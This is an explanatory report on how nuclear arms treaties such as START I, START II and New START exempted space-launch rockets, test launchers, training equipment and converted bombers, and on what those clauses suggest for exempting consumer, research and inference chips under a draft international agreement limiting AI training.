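# Exemptions in arms treaties and exemptions for consumer, research and inference chips

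## What is exempted when a treaty limits weapons or chips?

An exemption in an arms agreement is a rule that excludes an item of a limited kind from the count. A treaty may cap long-range missiles but not count some of those used to launch satellites, kept at test ranges or displayed in museums. People who draft possible agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar choice over computer chips. The processors that train the most capable AI models are closely related to those that render video games, and the same chips are also used for scientific work at universities and to answer chatbot queries. No treaty limiting AI chips is in force, so the evidence on chips comes from draft agreements, export rules and technical research, while most of the experience with exemptions comes from nuclear arms control.

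Limits need exemptions partly because some of the limited items have uses that nobody wants to stop. The rocket stages that carry a warhead can also put a satellite into orbit. A country that keeps missiles has to fire a few to check whether they still work, and it trains its crews on dummies. Few governments would sign a treaty that counted dummies toward the main limit, because they would have to scrap a real missile for each dummy they kept.

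Other items are exempted because they are too many or too small to watch. Nuclear treaties hardly faced this problem, because they dealt with a few thousand large objects on each side. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce AI agreements, cites a worldwide count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that hidden computing sites become harder to find as they shrink, since a small site looks like any other building and there are far more buildings to search. Nobody could check an agreement that required every chip to be declared, so some lower limit on size is hard to avoid.

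Any exemption can also create a loophole, which is a use that fits the exemption's wording but defeats the purpose of the limit. If a treaty doesn't count satellite rockets, a country could stockpile rockets that would serve as missiles in a war. A rule strict enough to prevent that may also hold back a civilian space programme. Drafters spend much of their effort looking for a tolerable compromise between these two risks.

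### Three nuclear treaties

Most of the nuclear examples come from three treaties between Washington and Moscow. They limit land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs), shorter-range land-based missiles, and heavy bombers. They also limit launchers, which are the silos, vehicles or tubes that fire missiles.

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and to build no more of them. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's reference page *INF Treaty*, the treaty ended on 2 August 2019, when the United States withdrew after years of each side accusing the other of violations.

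START I, the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, reduced long-range forces instead of abolishing a class of them. Its final ceilings for each side were 1,600 deployed ICBMs, SLBMs and heavy bombers, with 6,000 warheads attributed to them, according to the U.S. State Department's *START Treaty*. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty on 31 July 1991, and it entered into force on 5 December 1994, according to *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty I (START I)* (1991). It expired in December 2009.

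The *New START Treaty*, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, lowered the ceilings for each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not. It entered into force on 5 February 2011 for ten years. The two governments then used the one extension it permitted, which kept it in force until 5 February 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022).

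Nothing has replaced New START. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), President Trump turned down President Putin's offer to keep respecting the treaty's central limits while the two sides worked out a new framework, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a new kind of arms control that includes China. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, a podcast episode from two days after the treaty expired, Lewis and Stein (2026) mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, a period that would have ended in August.

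On 19 November 2026 the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Their joint statement included no steps toward limits on arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The promise had no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). As of December 2026 no negotiations were under way. All three treaties are now historical documents, useful as examples of drafting that was applied in practice for years.

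START I counted a deployed missile and its launcher as a single unit, and it treated every deployed launcher as if it held a missile, so an empty silo still counted toward the limit. The Congressional Research Service cites 100 American silos that stood empty from 2005 or 2008 but still counted because the United States had not destroyed them in the agreed way. Under such a rule, an item counts because of what it could do, regardless of how its owner is using it, and an owner who wants it excluded needs a clause that excludes it.

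### Four forms of exemption

Exemption clauses take four forms, which differ in how much they exempt and how much an inspector has to check afterwards.

A full exemption puts an item outside the limits. START I set no ceiling on missiles of a type developed and tested "solely" to intercept objects above the Earth's surface, such as incoming warheads. The word "solely" guarded against abuse, and so did a rule that once a party had flight-tested or deployed one ballistic missile of a type to deliver weapons, all ballistic missiles of that type counted as weapon carriers. New START repeated the exemption in almost the same words. For chips, a full exemption might free every gaming graphics card from an agreement, however many one owner had.

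A separate allowance excludes an item from the main limit and puts it under a smaller one. Under START I, each side could have up to 60 training launchers on top of its main limit. Each could hold only a dummy missile. Mobile training launchers also had to be incapable of launching a real ICBM and look different enough from real launchers for the other side to tell them apart by satellite. The most a country could gain by abusing such an allowance is roughly known in advance. An equivalent for chips would be a fixed quota for universities, for example, on top of a country's main limit.

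Some exemptions hold only for a stated purpose or in a stated place. The INF Treaty, which otherwise banned intermediate-range missiles, let each side keep launching certain booster rockets, which carry test objects to the speed and height researchers need. The boosters could be used only for research and development, to test objects other than the boosters themselves. They had to be launched from fixed, above-ground launchers at sites the parties had listed, and their stages had to be of an existing type different from those of the banned missiles. A chip agreement could likewise exempt a cluster if it only runs finished models, or if it stays in one declared building. Conditions on place are easier to check than conditions on purpose, because satellites can show where a launcher is but not what its owner intends.

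A treaty can also exempt an item after its owner physically converts it. The American B-1 bomber had stopped carrying nuclear weapons, but START I still counted each B-1 as one delivery vehicle and one warhead because the United States had never put it through the agreed conversion. Under New START, a whole bomber type left the treaty once a party had eliminated or converted the last nuclear-equipped bomber of that type. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States agreed to show Russia its converted B-1s in a one-time exhibition and to give them a visible distinguishing feature. The equivalent for chips would be a permanent change to the hardware, such as disabling the fast connections that let chips work together.

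Real clauses mix these forms. The INF booster rule set conditions on purpose and place, but it was also a separate allowance that limited each side to 35 launchers for such boosters at any one time. This mixture is sensible because the cap still limits the damage if the condition on purpose fails.

### How to measure chips and training

An AI chip is a processor suited to training or running AI models. Many are GPUs (graphics processing units), which were originally designed for computer graphics and do large numbers of simple calculations at once. Google's TPU (tensor processing unit) is an alternative designed for AI from the start.

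AI chips are mainly used for training and inference. Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers (hundreds of billions or more) that determine how it behaves. Inference runs the finished model, for example to answer a question. Many chips can do either job, which complicates any exemption that depends on the owner's intended use.

The size of a training run is usually given in FLOP (floating-point operations), the total number of additions and multiplications that the chips perform. FLOP/s measures how many the hardware can perform per second. A treaty can restrict what somebody does by setting a limit in FLOP, or what they own by setting one in FLOP/s. The distinction matters because the same run can be done quickly on many chips or slowly on a few.

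Chip speed is usually measured against the H100, a data-centre chip from the American company NVIDIA. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second on numbers 16 bits (binary digits) long, and that speed is one H100-equivalent. Sixteen H100s together perform 15,824 trillion operations a second. At that rate, a run of 10^22 FLOP takes a little over seven days, and a run of 10^24 FLOP, a hundred times larger, takes about two years. Chips rarely reach their full rated speed, so real runs would take longer.

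Speed alone can mislead, because chips work faster on shorter numbers. A chip may perform twice as many operations a second at 8 bits as at 16 without being a better chip. US export rules deal with this by using Total Processing Performance (TPP), which multiplies the operation rate by the length of the numbers:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS stands for trillions of multiply-accumulate steps a second. Each step is one multiplication and one addition, hence the factor of two. (The figure leaves out the extra speed that some chips gain by skipping zeros.) For the H100, the first two terms together come to 989, so:

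- one H100: 989 × 16 bits = 15,824 TPP
- sixteen H100s: 15,824 × 16 chips = 253,184 TPP

The number 15,824 appears twice here, as the TPP of one H100 and as the combined speed of sixteen H100s in trillions of operations a second. The figures match by coincidence, because TPP multiplies one H100's speed of 989 trillion operations a second by 16 bits, and the combined speed multiplies it by 16 chips.

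FLOP/s and TPP don't measure how well chips work as a group. That depends a good deal on interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which chips exchange data. A large training run spreads one model over thousands of chips, which have to keep passing intermediate results to each other, and slow links leave them idle. Memory matters too, because the chips have to hold the model's parameters. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so sixteen have 1,280.

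### A draft agreement on AI training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts these measures into treaty language. Its four authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and their draft rests on the view that AI far beyond human ability could cause human extinction. No state has adopted the draft, and they write that the political will for it does not exist. They also call their numbers guesses that need further study. Readers who doubt the extinction argument can still use the draft because its definitions are precise enough to debate.

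The United States and China would lead a coalition and sit on its Executive Council. A Coalition Technical Body would run the daily work and propose changes to the technical rules, with each Council member able to veto its decisions. The main rules on training and chips are these:

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training run up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or oversight |
| Training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Report in advance, approval, monitoring |
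| Training run above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Post-training run above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Set of chips above 16 H100-equivalents | In a declared and monitored facility |

Before a run in the middle band could begin, the developer's government would have to provide an estimate of the run's size and give supervised access to all the code and data. Inspectors representing the United States and China would both have to approve the run in writing, at the site, and either could refuse. The run could use only techniques from an approved list.

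Post-training means further training of a model after its first, large run. The draft counts any further training of models that predate the agreement as post-training. According to Scher and colleagues, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10^24. Developers have released many of these models openly, so nobody could stop people from using them, but Scher and colleagues think an agreement could still prevent large modifications.

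The agreement's chip rule applies to covered chip clusters, which are sets of AI chips whose combined speed or memory exceeds that of 16 H100s. This threshold is meant to exempt ordinary owners without making evasion easy. Chips belong to the same set if they share a location, if the connections between separate machines add up to more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they are networked to work on a task together. Three servers with eight H100s each, in one building, would be a covered cluster. Within 120 days of the agreement's start, each party would have to move all its covered clusters into declared facilities and file a register of them, which it would update at least every 90 days.

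These articles exempt owners of only a few chips from declaring them and accepting monitoring. START I instead exempted some launchers from a numerical limit, whereas these articles set no limit on how many chips a country may own. The effect is still comparable, because the ban on large training runs depends on knowing where the chips are.

The draft defines AI chips as "specialized integrated circuits designed primarily for AI computations", including GPUs and TPUs. The term may also include hardware designed for other purposes that could be effectively repurposed, and the draft leaves a more exact definition to a later annex. The authors concede in their notes that there "isn't a bright line" between AI chips and others, and they rely instead on the combined speed of a cluster. If the chips could train or run AI models and together exceed the threshold, the owner must submit to monitoring.

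START I listed the existing missile types by name, six American and twelve Soviet, so anyone could check whether a given missile was on the list. A chip agreement could also list products by name, but new chips appear often and their makers can alter a design to stay off the list. A threshold on combined speed avoids that problem, but it makes a gaming card's exemption depend on how many other cards are nearby.

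The exemption for small sets of chips bars owners from combining them into a covered cluster, rotating them among sites to defeat monitoring, or using them for banned training. A separate article covers verification. The draft also lets the technical body exempt activities such as safety tests, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and these exemptions could allow training runs above 10^24 FLOP under its oversight. Broken and surplus chips would count as working chips until the technical body had certified their destruction, much as the empty American silos continued to count under START I.

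Limits on chips can also become outdated faster than limits on missiles did. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a set of chips too small to matter when the treaty was signed could become dangerous a few years later with the same hardware. Partly for this reason, they would restrict AI research. Their draft would also let the head of the technical body lower the 16-chip threshold immediately if delay posed a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it.

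## Did a missile used as a space rocket still count under START?

A satellite rocket and an intercontinental missile work in much the same way. Each is a stack of stages with their own engines and fuel. The first stage lifts the stack off the ground and drops away, and then the next one takes over. Engineers can turn an old missile's stages into a space-launch vehicle by adding one or two new stages and putting a satellite on top. A country could therefore use an exemption for space launch to hide a reserve of missiles.

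START I made this risk pressing by creating a surplus of missiles. Under the treaty's counting rules, the Soviet Union had 2,500 missiles and bombers in September 1990 and the United States had 2,246, according to the American commentary in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*. The treaty limited each country to 1,600, so the Soviet Union had to remove 900 and the United States 646. A missile removed from its silo could still fly, and its owner could sell a satellite launch on it instead of scrapping it.

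The treaty treated the launcher and the missile separately. A launcher at a declared space site did not count toward the limit of 1,600, but it did count toward a smaller one. The missile stayed under the treaty's rules until its owner launched or destroyed it, even if it was meant to carry a satellite.

### Launchers at space sites

START I counted every deployed launcher, loaded or empty, so the exemption for space launch depends on the meaning of "deployed". The U.S. State Department's *Terms and Their Definitions*, a treaty annex, defines a deployed silo launcher as any ICBM silo except a test silo, a training silo or a silo at a space launch facility. A matching definition excludes mobile launchers at those facilities. A silo at a space launch facility therefore did not count toward the 1,600 limit, even with a complete missile in it.

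Without a further rule, either side could have declared a missile field to be a spaceport. To prevent this, the treaty text published by the U.S. State Department set separate limits for space launch. Each side could have up to five space launch facilities with a total of 20 launchers. At most ten of those could be silos or mobile launchers, which are the most useful in a war because they protect or hide the missile. The rest had to be exposed launch pads or launchers for submarine missiles. No facility could hold more missiles than it had launchers, which prevented either side from stockpiling spare missiles there.

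The parties could change the limits on facilities and launchers by agreement. They did so for silos and mobile launchers in Agreement 45, which is in the U.S. Department of Defense's list of the treaty's implementing agreements.

These caps limited what a country could gain by cheating. START I barred both sides from deploying a missile with more than ten warheads, so a country that secretly armed a missile in each of its 20 space launchers would have gained at most 200 warheads, or about 3 per cent of the 6,000 it was allowed.

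Location rules kept space launch sites away from the missile force. A space launch facility could not overlap an ICBM base. It also had to be at least 100 kilometres from any base with missile silos or missile trains, and from any area where road-mobile missiles operated. Deployed silos had to be inside ICBM bases. A silo's position in satellite images therefore showed whether it belonged to the missile force or the space programme.

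The treaty also barred both sides from launching an ICBM or SLBM carrying a re-entry vehicle from a space launch facility. A re-entry vehicle is the part of a missile that survives the fall back through the atmosphere and delivers the weapon. A satellite doesn't need one, so a rocket carrying one would have suggested a weapon test.

Each side had to report what it kept at its space sites. The parties shared a database of the items under the treaty and notified each other of movements, flight tests and changes to the database. These notifications went through permanent communication centres, and the receiving side had to acknowledge each one within an hour.

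START defined a flight test as any launch and subsequent flight of a missile, so using an ICBM to put a satellite into orbit counted as one. The owner had to broadcast the measurements the missile took in flight and afterwards hand over recordings of them. Each side could encrypt or withhold the measurements from up to eleven flights a year.

### A satellite launch from a missile base

The exemption for space launchers was optional. The treaty defined a space launch facility as a "specified" facility, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions* explains that a site was "specified" only if its owner had declared it. An owner who declared a site could leave the launchers there out of the main count but had to accept the caps and the distance rules.

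Russia made its Dnepr rocket from the SS-18, a silo-based missile so large that START I gave it a limit of its own. In the mid-2000s Russia was preparing to launch satellites from Dombarovsky, a missile base that had 52 active silos in 2004, spread over an area of roughly 150 by 130 kilometres. A declared space site there would have broken the rules on overlap and distance.

Russia could avoid the problem by not declaring a space launch facility. The treaty's main articles did not forbid launching a satellite from an ordinary deployed silo, and the silo would have kept counting toward the limit of 1,600. This would have weakened the separation between space sites and missile bases, but it would have given Russia no extra launchers, so it wasn't a loophole.

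### Why the missile stayed under the treaty

Bombers could leave the main count through an agreed conversion, but the Federation of American Scientists' commentary on the definitions states that the treaty had no provisions for converting ballistic missiles. According to the Federation, an ICBM with a non-nuclear warhead was still an ICBM. The same logic applied to one carrying a satellite.

A missile could remain subject to START without counting toward the treaty's main limit of 1,600. That limit excluded "non-deployed" missiles, meaning those not in a deployed launcher. Their owner could still keep them only at certain kinds of declared site, such as storage facilities, factories, test ranges and space launch facilities, and no single move between sites could take longer than 30 days.

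START I also limited each side to 250 non-deployed missiles of the types that used mobile launchers, such as the Russian SS-25. It set no overall cap on stored missiles of the types that used only silos, such as the SS-18. A government that wanted a reserve of silo missiles could legally keep them in a warehouse, so it had no need to disguise them as satellite rockets. It would have run short of launchers before missiles, and the treaty did limit launchers.

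### Pegasus, a rocket with no military past

The treaty did not cover newly designed space rockets. Pegasus is an American satellite rocket that an aircraft carries to altitude and releases. START I banned air-launched ballistic missiles with ranges above 600 kilometres. If Pegasus had counted as a ballistic missile, it would have been illegal despite the allowance for space sites.

On 7 January 1991, nearly seven months before START was signed, American negotiators gave the Soviet side a formal written statement about Pegasus. They argued that it did not meet the definition of a "weapons-delivery vehicle" or a "ballistic missile", so START did not apply to it. The Soviet side accepted this, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Agreed Statements*.

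START I defined a ballistic missile as a weapon-delivery vehicle that follows a ballistic path, like a thrown stone, for most of its flight. A weapon-delivery vehicle had to belong to a type that had been flight-tested or deployed as a weapon at least once. Pegasus used newly designed and newly manufactured stages, and no rocket of its type had ever served as a weapon, so it was neither a weapon-delivery vehicle nor a ballistic missile under the treaty.

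A rocket made from an old missile could not pass the same test, because its type had flown as a weapon. The treaty could therefore cover one rocket and not another, even if both could put the same satellite into the same orbit.

This approach classifies a rocket by its past use, regardless of what it could do. The United States could build as many Pegasus rockets as it liked, and the Soviet Union had no right under START to inspect them. The main protection was that the first weapon test of a Pegasus would have made every Pegasus count as a weapon-delivery vehicle. A military that skipped the test would have had to rely on an untested weapon.

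### Rockets made from missile stages

The treaty text did not specify how to treat a rocket that was part missile and part new. The parties discussed this in the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, where they settled questions about carrying out the treaty. By then Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had taken over the Soviet Union's obligations.

Their main decision was Joint Statement 21, of 28 September 1995, in the U.S. State Department's *JCIC Joint Statements*. Under it, a rocket that contained the first stage of a listed ICBM or SLBM was subject to the treaty as if it were a missile of that type, while one that contained only upper stages from a missile was not covered.

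START I already used the first stage this way for missiles stored in pieces, counting each first stage as one missile. The rule is practical because every missile has exactly one first stage, which is large and hard to replace. It also avoids arguments about how much of a rocket is new. A chip agreement could likewise count each processor, regardless of where it is installed or what the machine is for.

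Joint Statement 21 also dealt with a rocket that Russia had named Start. The rocket combined the three stages of an SS-25 with two new ones, which caused two technical problems.

One problem was how the Start rocket was packaged. Crews kept the SS-25 missile fully assembled in a launch canister, a tube used for both transport and firing, and the treaty counted such missiles by the canister. The Start's canister had two sections. One held the first two SS-25 stages and a new stage, and the other held the third SS-25 stage and another new stage. Under a strict reading of the treaty, this could have made the SS-25 a type kept in stages. The treaty would then have counted bare first stages, rather than canisters, for all SS-25s, and a different set of factories could have qualified as missile plants.

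The parties agreed that the Start would not have this effect. In return, Russia had to keep the two sections together in exactly this arrangement until it prepared the rocket for launch at a space launch facility or test range. The parties agreed to decide on other rockets case by case.

The other problem was that START defined a missile with a different number of stages as a new type. The parties decided that a space rocket would not become a new type merely because its stages, size, fuel or weight differed from the original missile's, as long as nobody flew it with a re-entry vehicle. They also waived the exhibitions at which each side showed its missiles to the other's inspectors.

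The owner of such a rocket instead had to supply information about it in advance. Joint Statement 31, of March 1999, listed the required details: the rocket's name, the missile that supplied its first stage, the number of stages, the origin of any upper stages taken from missiles, its length, its fuelled weight and its launch method. The information was normally due ten days before the first rocket of its kind left a missile factory or was assembled elsewhere, so the other side knew what the rocket looked like before it appeared in satellite pictures.

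### Launches from other countries

Commercial customers may want to launch from a site abroad, for example one closer to the equator. START I barred both sides from basing missiles outside their territory, and from transferring them to other countries except under existing arrangements such as American sales to Britain. A missile-derived rocket was legally a missile, so shipping one to a foreign spaceport looked like a violation.

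Joint Statement 21 solved this by declaring that a rocket at a foreign space launch facility was not "based" there. The country that sent it had to keep ownership and control of the rocket, its launcher and its support equipment. Joint Statement 32, of July 1999, added that the owner had to bring the launchers home before the foreign site closed. The owner could bring empty canisters home for reuse or destroy them on site, in the open and visible to satellites. It had to give at least five days' notice before any of this equipment left.

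In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Unclassified Annex to the Statement by the United States Representative* (2000), the United States also said it intended to consult the other parties at least 120 days before declaring a space site abroad, and to tell them where the site was, how long it would operate and which rockets would go there. American personnel would operate the rockets. The United States added that the other parties had no veto and that consultation should not delay commercial launches.

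### From an SS-25 to a satellite launch

To see how these rules fit together, suppose Russia took an SS-25 out of service and used its stages for a Start rocket.

| Step | Did the missile count toward the 1,600? | Other rules on the missile |
|---|---|---|
| On its mobile launcher at a base | Yes, as one unit with the launcher | Warhead limits |
| Off the launcher but still at the base, with no replacement | Yes, as if still on the launcher | Warhead limits |
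| In storage | No | Limit of 250 stored missiles of mobile types |
| As part of a Start rocket | No | Still an SS-25, so still within the 250 |
| At a space launch facility | No | Still within the 250, and no more missiles than launchers at the site |
| After the launch | No | None |

After removing a missile from its launcher, Russia still had to eliminate the launcher or move it out of the deployed category under the treaty's rules. The launcher at the space site counted toward the cap of 20. If it was mobile, it also counted toward each side's limit of 110 non-deployed mobile launchers.

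A missile stopped counting under START once it was launched. According to the American commentary on the agreed statements, a flight test removed a mobile-type missile from the count, and a satellite launch was a flight test. Launching satellites was therefore a legitimate way to get rid of surplus missiles, and each launch left a government with fewer missiles it could turn back into weapons.

### How later treaties changed the exemption

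START II, which the United States and Russia signed in 1993, would have limited every land-based missile to one warhead. It required both sides to eliminate or convert all launchers for ICBMs with more than one warhead, including test and training launchers, by 1 January 2003. The text in Archivio Disarmo's *START II* (1993) exempts launchers at the space launch sites that START I allowed, but only those for ICBMs "other than heavy ICBMs".

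The carve-out was aimed at the SS-18. In 1990 the Soviet Union had 308 of these heavy missiles, and the treaty's rules counted ten warheads on each, or 3,080 in total. If ordinary missiles carried only one warhead each, an SS-18 in a space-launch silo would have been worth ten of them, so the same exemption would have been more dangerous than it was under START I. The treaty never took effect, but its drafters had seen that an allowance can become too generous when the main limit is lowered.

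New START, which the parties did apply, dropped the separate allowance for launchers. It defined a launcher at a space launch facility as non-deployed, as New Paradigms Forum's *Does “New START” Fumble Reloads and Rail-Mobile ICBMs?*, a critique of the treaty, points out. Each non-deployed ICBM launcher counted as one toward the limit of 800 launchers and bombers, according to the treaty text in Atomwaffen A-Z's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*. Such a launcher did not count toward the lower limit of 700 on deployed missiles and bombers.

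A country that had deployed the full 700 could have only 100 non-deployed launchers and bombers in total, and each silo it kept for satellites counted toward that 100. Countries therefore had much less reason to label a military silo a space silo, because the label no longer excluded it from the overall total.

The New Paradigms Forum objected that New START seemed to allow unlimited spare missiles, and that its limit of 1,550 warheads covered only those on deployed missiles. If that reading is right, a government could have openly kept a reserve of missiles without claiming they were for space launch.

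### Did anyone abuse the allowance?

The commission's published statements contain no sign that either side hid weapons among its space rockets. This is weak evidence that neither did, because the statements record what the parties agreed on and would not normally include accusations.

Inspectors also seem to have had little access to the space sites. Russia separated part of Nenoksa, a test range for submarine missiles, and declared it a space launch facility. The new site diagram dated from 5 December 1994, the day START I entered into force, and the United States accepted it in March 2000. The U.S. Department of Defense said Russia would let American inspectors onto the separated land once, during their next visit to the test range. They probably would not have needed this permission if they could already inspect the site regularly.

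Cheating would have brought little benefit, which is the better reason to doubt that anyone did it. Even 20 armed missiles at space sites would have been a small addition to a force of 1,600 missiles and bombers, and they would have stood at declared places that the other side could watch by satellite and target in a war. To prepare a new kind of missile under the cover of space launch, a country would have had to fly it with a re-entry vehicle. The treaty banned such flights from the space sites, and the other side had a good chance of detecting them.

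A missile's owner needs visible flight tests before trusting it as a weapon, but the owner of a computing cluster can switch from running a model to training one much less visibly. The cap on numbers would therefore be the easiest START I restraint to carry over to an exemption for chips.

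## How did treaties treat test, training and converted weapons?

Nuclear powers test-fire a few missiles from their stockpiles, train crews on dummy missiles, and need launchers to test new designs. Their air forces also set aside some bombers for flight tests and others for training.

An exemption for test equipment is riskier than one for dummies, because test equipment has to work. START I defined a test launcher essentially as any ICBM or SLBM launcher within a test range, according to the U.S. State Department's published definitions. A silo there could be identical to one at a missile base and fire the same missile. Without a cap on test launchers, a country at the limit of 1,600 could have dug 300 more silos at a range, called them test silos, and loaded them as a reserve force that didn't count toward the limit.

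Training equipment is safer if it can't fire. START I required this of mobile training launchers, but it defined a silo training launcher more loosely, as a full-scale silo launcher "specified for training purposes". The treaty banned launches from such silos but did not require them to be unable to launch a missile, so a cap on numbers mattered for training silos too.

### Numbers and places

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited missile defences, but its Article IV allowed each side 15 launchers at agreed test ranges that did not count towards the main limit. SALT II, a 1979 treaty that never entered into force, left test and training launchers out of its ceiling. It set no fixed number for them, but its Article VII barred a "significant increase", which the parties defined as 15 per cent or more. This more or less froze the existing stock, so a country that already had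 many test launchers could keep them.

START I gave both sides the same fixed allowances for test, training and converted weapons. New START dropped most of these allowances and counted the equipment toward its overall limit of 800 launchers and bombers. The table compares the two treaties, using the START I articles published by the U.S. State Department and the New START text in Atomwaffen A-Z. In the table, a "former" bomber is a reconnaissance, tanker or jamming aircraft with a bomber's airframe but no equipment for nuclear weapons or for attacking ground targets.

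| Item | START I: number for each side | START I: permitted place | New START |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test launchers | 45 for seven years, then 40 | Test ranges | No separate cap; test ranges only; within the 800 |
| Missiles at test ranges | 35 for seven years, then 25 | Test ranges | No cap |
| Training launchers | 60 | Silos: training facilities and silo missile bases, with one per missile type at each base | No separate cap; missile bases, training facilities or test ranges; within the 800 |
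| Working mobile launchers used for training | 40 | Training facilities | No separate cap; within the 800 |
| Test bombers | 20 | Flight-test centres and bomber factories | 10; flight-test centres only; within the 800 |
| Training, former and non-nuclear bombers | 75 in total | Training bombers at training facilities; non-nuclear bombers at bases without nuclear ones | No cap on non-nuclear bombers; normally at separate bases; outside the 800 |

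START I required owners to report movements, flight tests and database changes for all these items, as well as conversions and eliminations. New START also required notice of changes. For example, if a crew removed a missile from its launcher for maintenance, both became non-deployed and the owner had five days to report it, according to the American commentary in the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*.

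Under START I, test ranges and space launch sites had to be at least 100 kilometres from missile bases. Test launchers had to stay at the ranges, except for missile trains, which had to travel to be tested properly. Only one train, with at most three launchers, could be outside the ranges at a time, and it had to return to the range it had left within 30 days.

The drafters also foresaw that a country might send working mobile launchers to a range to get them out of the main count. The country could keep counting a visiting launcher toward the 1,600, but then the visit could last no more than 45 days. Otherwise, it had to count the launcher as a test launcher, which used up part of its allowance for those.

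### How much the allowances added

The START I allowances for launchers and bombers in the table add up as follows, once the seven-year reduction period was over:

40 + 60 + 40 + 20 + 75 = 235

That is 14.7 per cent of the main limit of 1,600. This share overstates what a country could have gained by cheating, because much of this equipment was of little use in a war. Mobile training launchers couldn't fire. The training, former and non-nuclear bombers had no nuclear equipment, so their owner would have had to refit them first.

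The items closest to combat use were the 25 missiles at test ranges, the 20 test bombers and the 40 working mobile launchers at training facilities. They total 85, or 5.3 per cent of the main limit, and the mobile launchers would still have needed missiles from storage. Much of the restraint came from the cap on missiles at the ranges, which was lower than the cap on launchers. At least 15 of the 40 test launchers would therefore have been empty unless the owner broke another rule.

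New START allowed a similar margin in a simpler way. Its limits of 700 deployed and 800 in total left room for 100 non-deployed launchers and bombers, or 14.3 per cent of the deployed limit. According to the American commentary, the overall limit was meant to stop either side from using non-deployed launchers and bombers to "break out" of the treaty. The 100 had to cover test and training launchers, empty silos and submarines under repair, so each extra test silo left less room for the rest. The limits did not cover exposed launch pads used for tests, training or space launch, which counted as neither deployed nor non-deployed.

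### Exceptions for single sites and aircraft

Some equipment did not fit any of START I's categories, so the parties dealt with it in a legally binding annex, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Agreed Statements*.

The United States had three engineering models of missile silos at Hill Air Force Base in Utah. Engineers used them for development work, and some could hold more than one type of missile. They might have counted as real silos under the treaty's definitions. According to the Federation of American Scientists' commentary, the parties agreed that Hill could have up to four, one for each type of American ICBM its engineers might need to support at the same time. The models counted toward the 60 training launchers and had their own category in the treaty's database. The Soviet Union gave up the right to inspect them, so it relied mainly on their low number.

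START I required 100 kilometres between missile training facilities and test ranges, so the Soviet Union needed an exception for its training facility at Plesetsk, which was closer than that to a test range. An agreed statement waived the rule for the existing facility and limited the facility to 12 non-deployed mobile launchers. Once the Soviet Union closed the facility under the treaty's procedures, it could not reopen it.

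The third case involved three Bison bombers that the Soviet Union had converted to carry oversized cargo for its space shuttle. They were no longer bombers, but they didn't meet the definition of a former bomber because they weren't reconnaissance, tanker or jamming aircraft. The parties left these three out of the count and agreed that every other Bison was a former bomber, which put the rest of the fleet under the joint cap of 75.

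At least one exception had no numerical limit. The parties exempted 37 Tu-95RTs naval reconnaissance aircraft, but they exempted "all airplanes" of the Tu-142 type, an anti-submarine aircraft almost identical in design to the Tu-95 bomber. The Soviet Union could therefore have built more Tu-142s without using up any allowance. The treaty's definition of a heavy bomber already left out some purely maritime aircraft, but not those with a design essentially identical to a counted bomber's, so the Tu-142 needed an exception.

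The Hill clause is probably the most useful model for a chip agreement. It named one site, tied the number of items to a specific technical need and counted them against an existing allowance. A clause for a named research cluster could do the same. This approach works for a few unusual cases, but negotiators could not write a separate clause for every university.

### How an item left the count

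A weapon could also leave START I's main count during the life of the treaty. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Conversion or Elimination of the Items* sets out the routes, including these:

| Route | What the owner had to do | How the other side could check |
|---|---|---|
| Flight test of a mobile-type missile | Give notice and launch it | Satellites and other remote sensors |
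| Ground test of a mobile-type missile | Report the test and destroy the remains | Inspection of the destruction |
| Bomber conversion | Alter the weapons bays and outside attachment points | Inspection within 20 days |
| Static display, for example in a museum | Make the item unusable | Inspection within 30 days |
| Ground trainer made from a bomber | Remove a third of each wing or the whole tail fin | In satellite view for 90 days |
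| Damage beyond repair | Report it and destroy the item | Inspection of the destruction |
| Accidental loss | Report the loss | No inspection procedure |

The treaty had small, separate allowances for displays and ground trainers. After signing it, each side could put up to 20 missiles, 20 launchers, 20 launch canisters and 20 bombers on display, and could turn five bombers into ground trainers. An owner who took an item off display had to destroy it, so museums could not be used for storage.

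Accidental loss was the easiest route to abuse because the owner alone judged whether a loss had occurred. According to the Federation of American Scientists' commentary on notifications, the owner had to report the date, the approximate or assumed location and, if known, the circumstances. A government could have reported a missile as lost and hidden it, but it would have had to keep the missile away from every site inspectors visited, and inspectors could read the serial numbers on mobile missiles. False reports might have hidden one or two missiles, but a long series of reported accidents would have looked suspicious.

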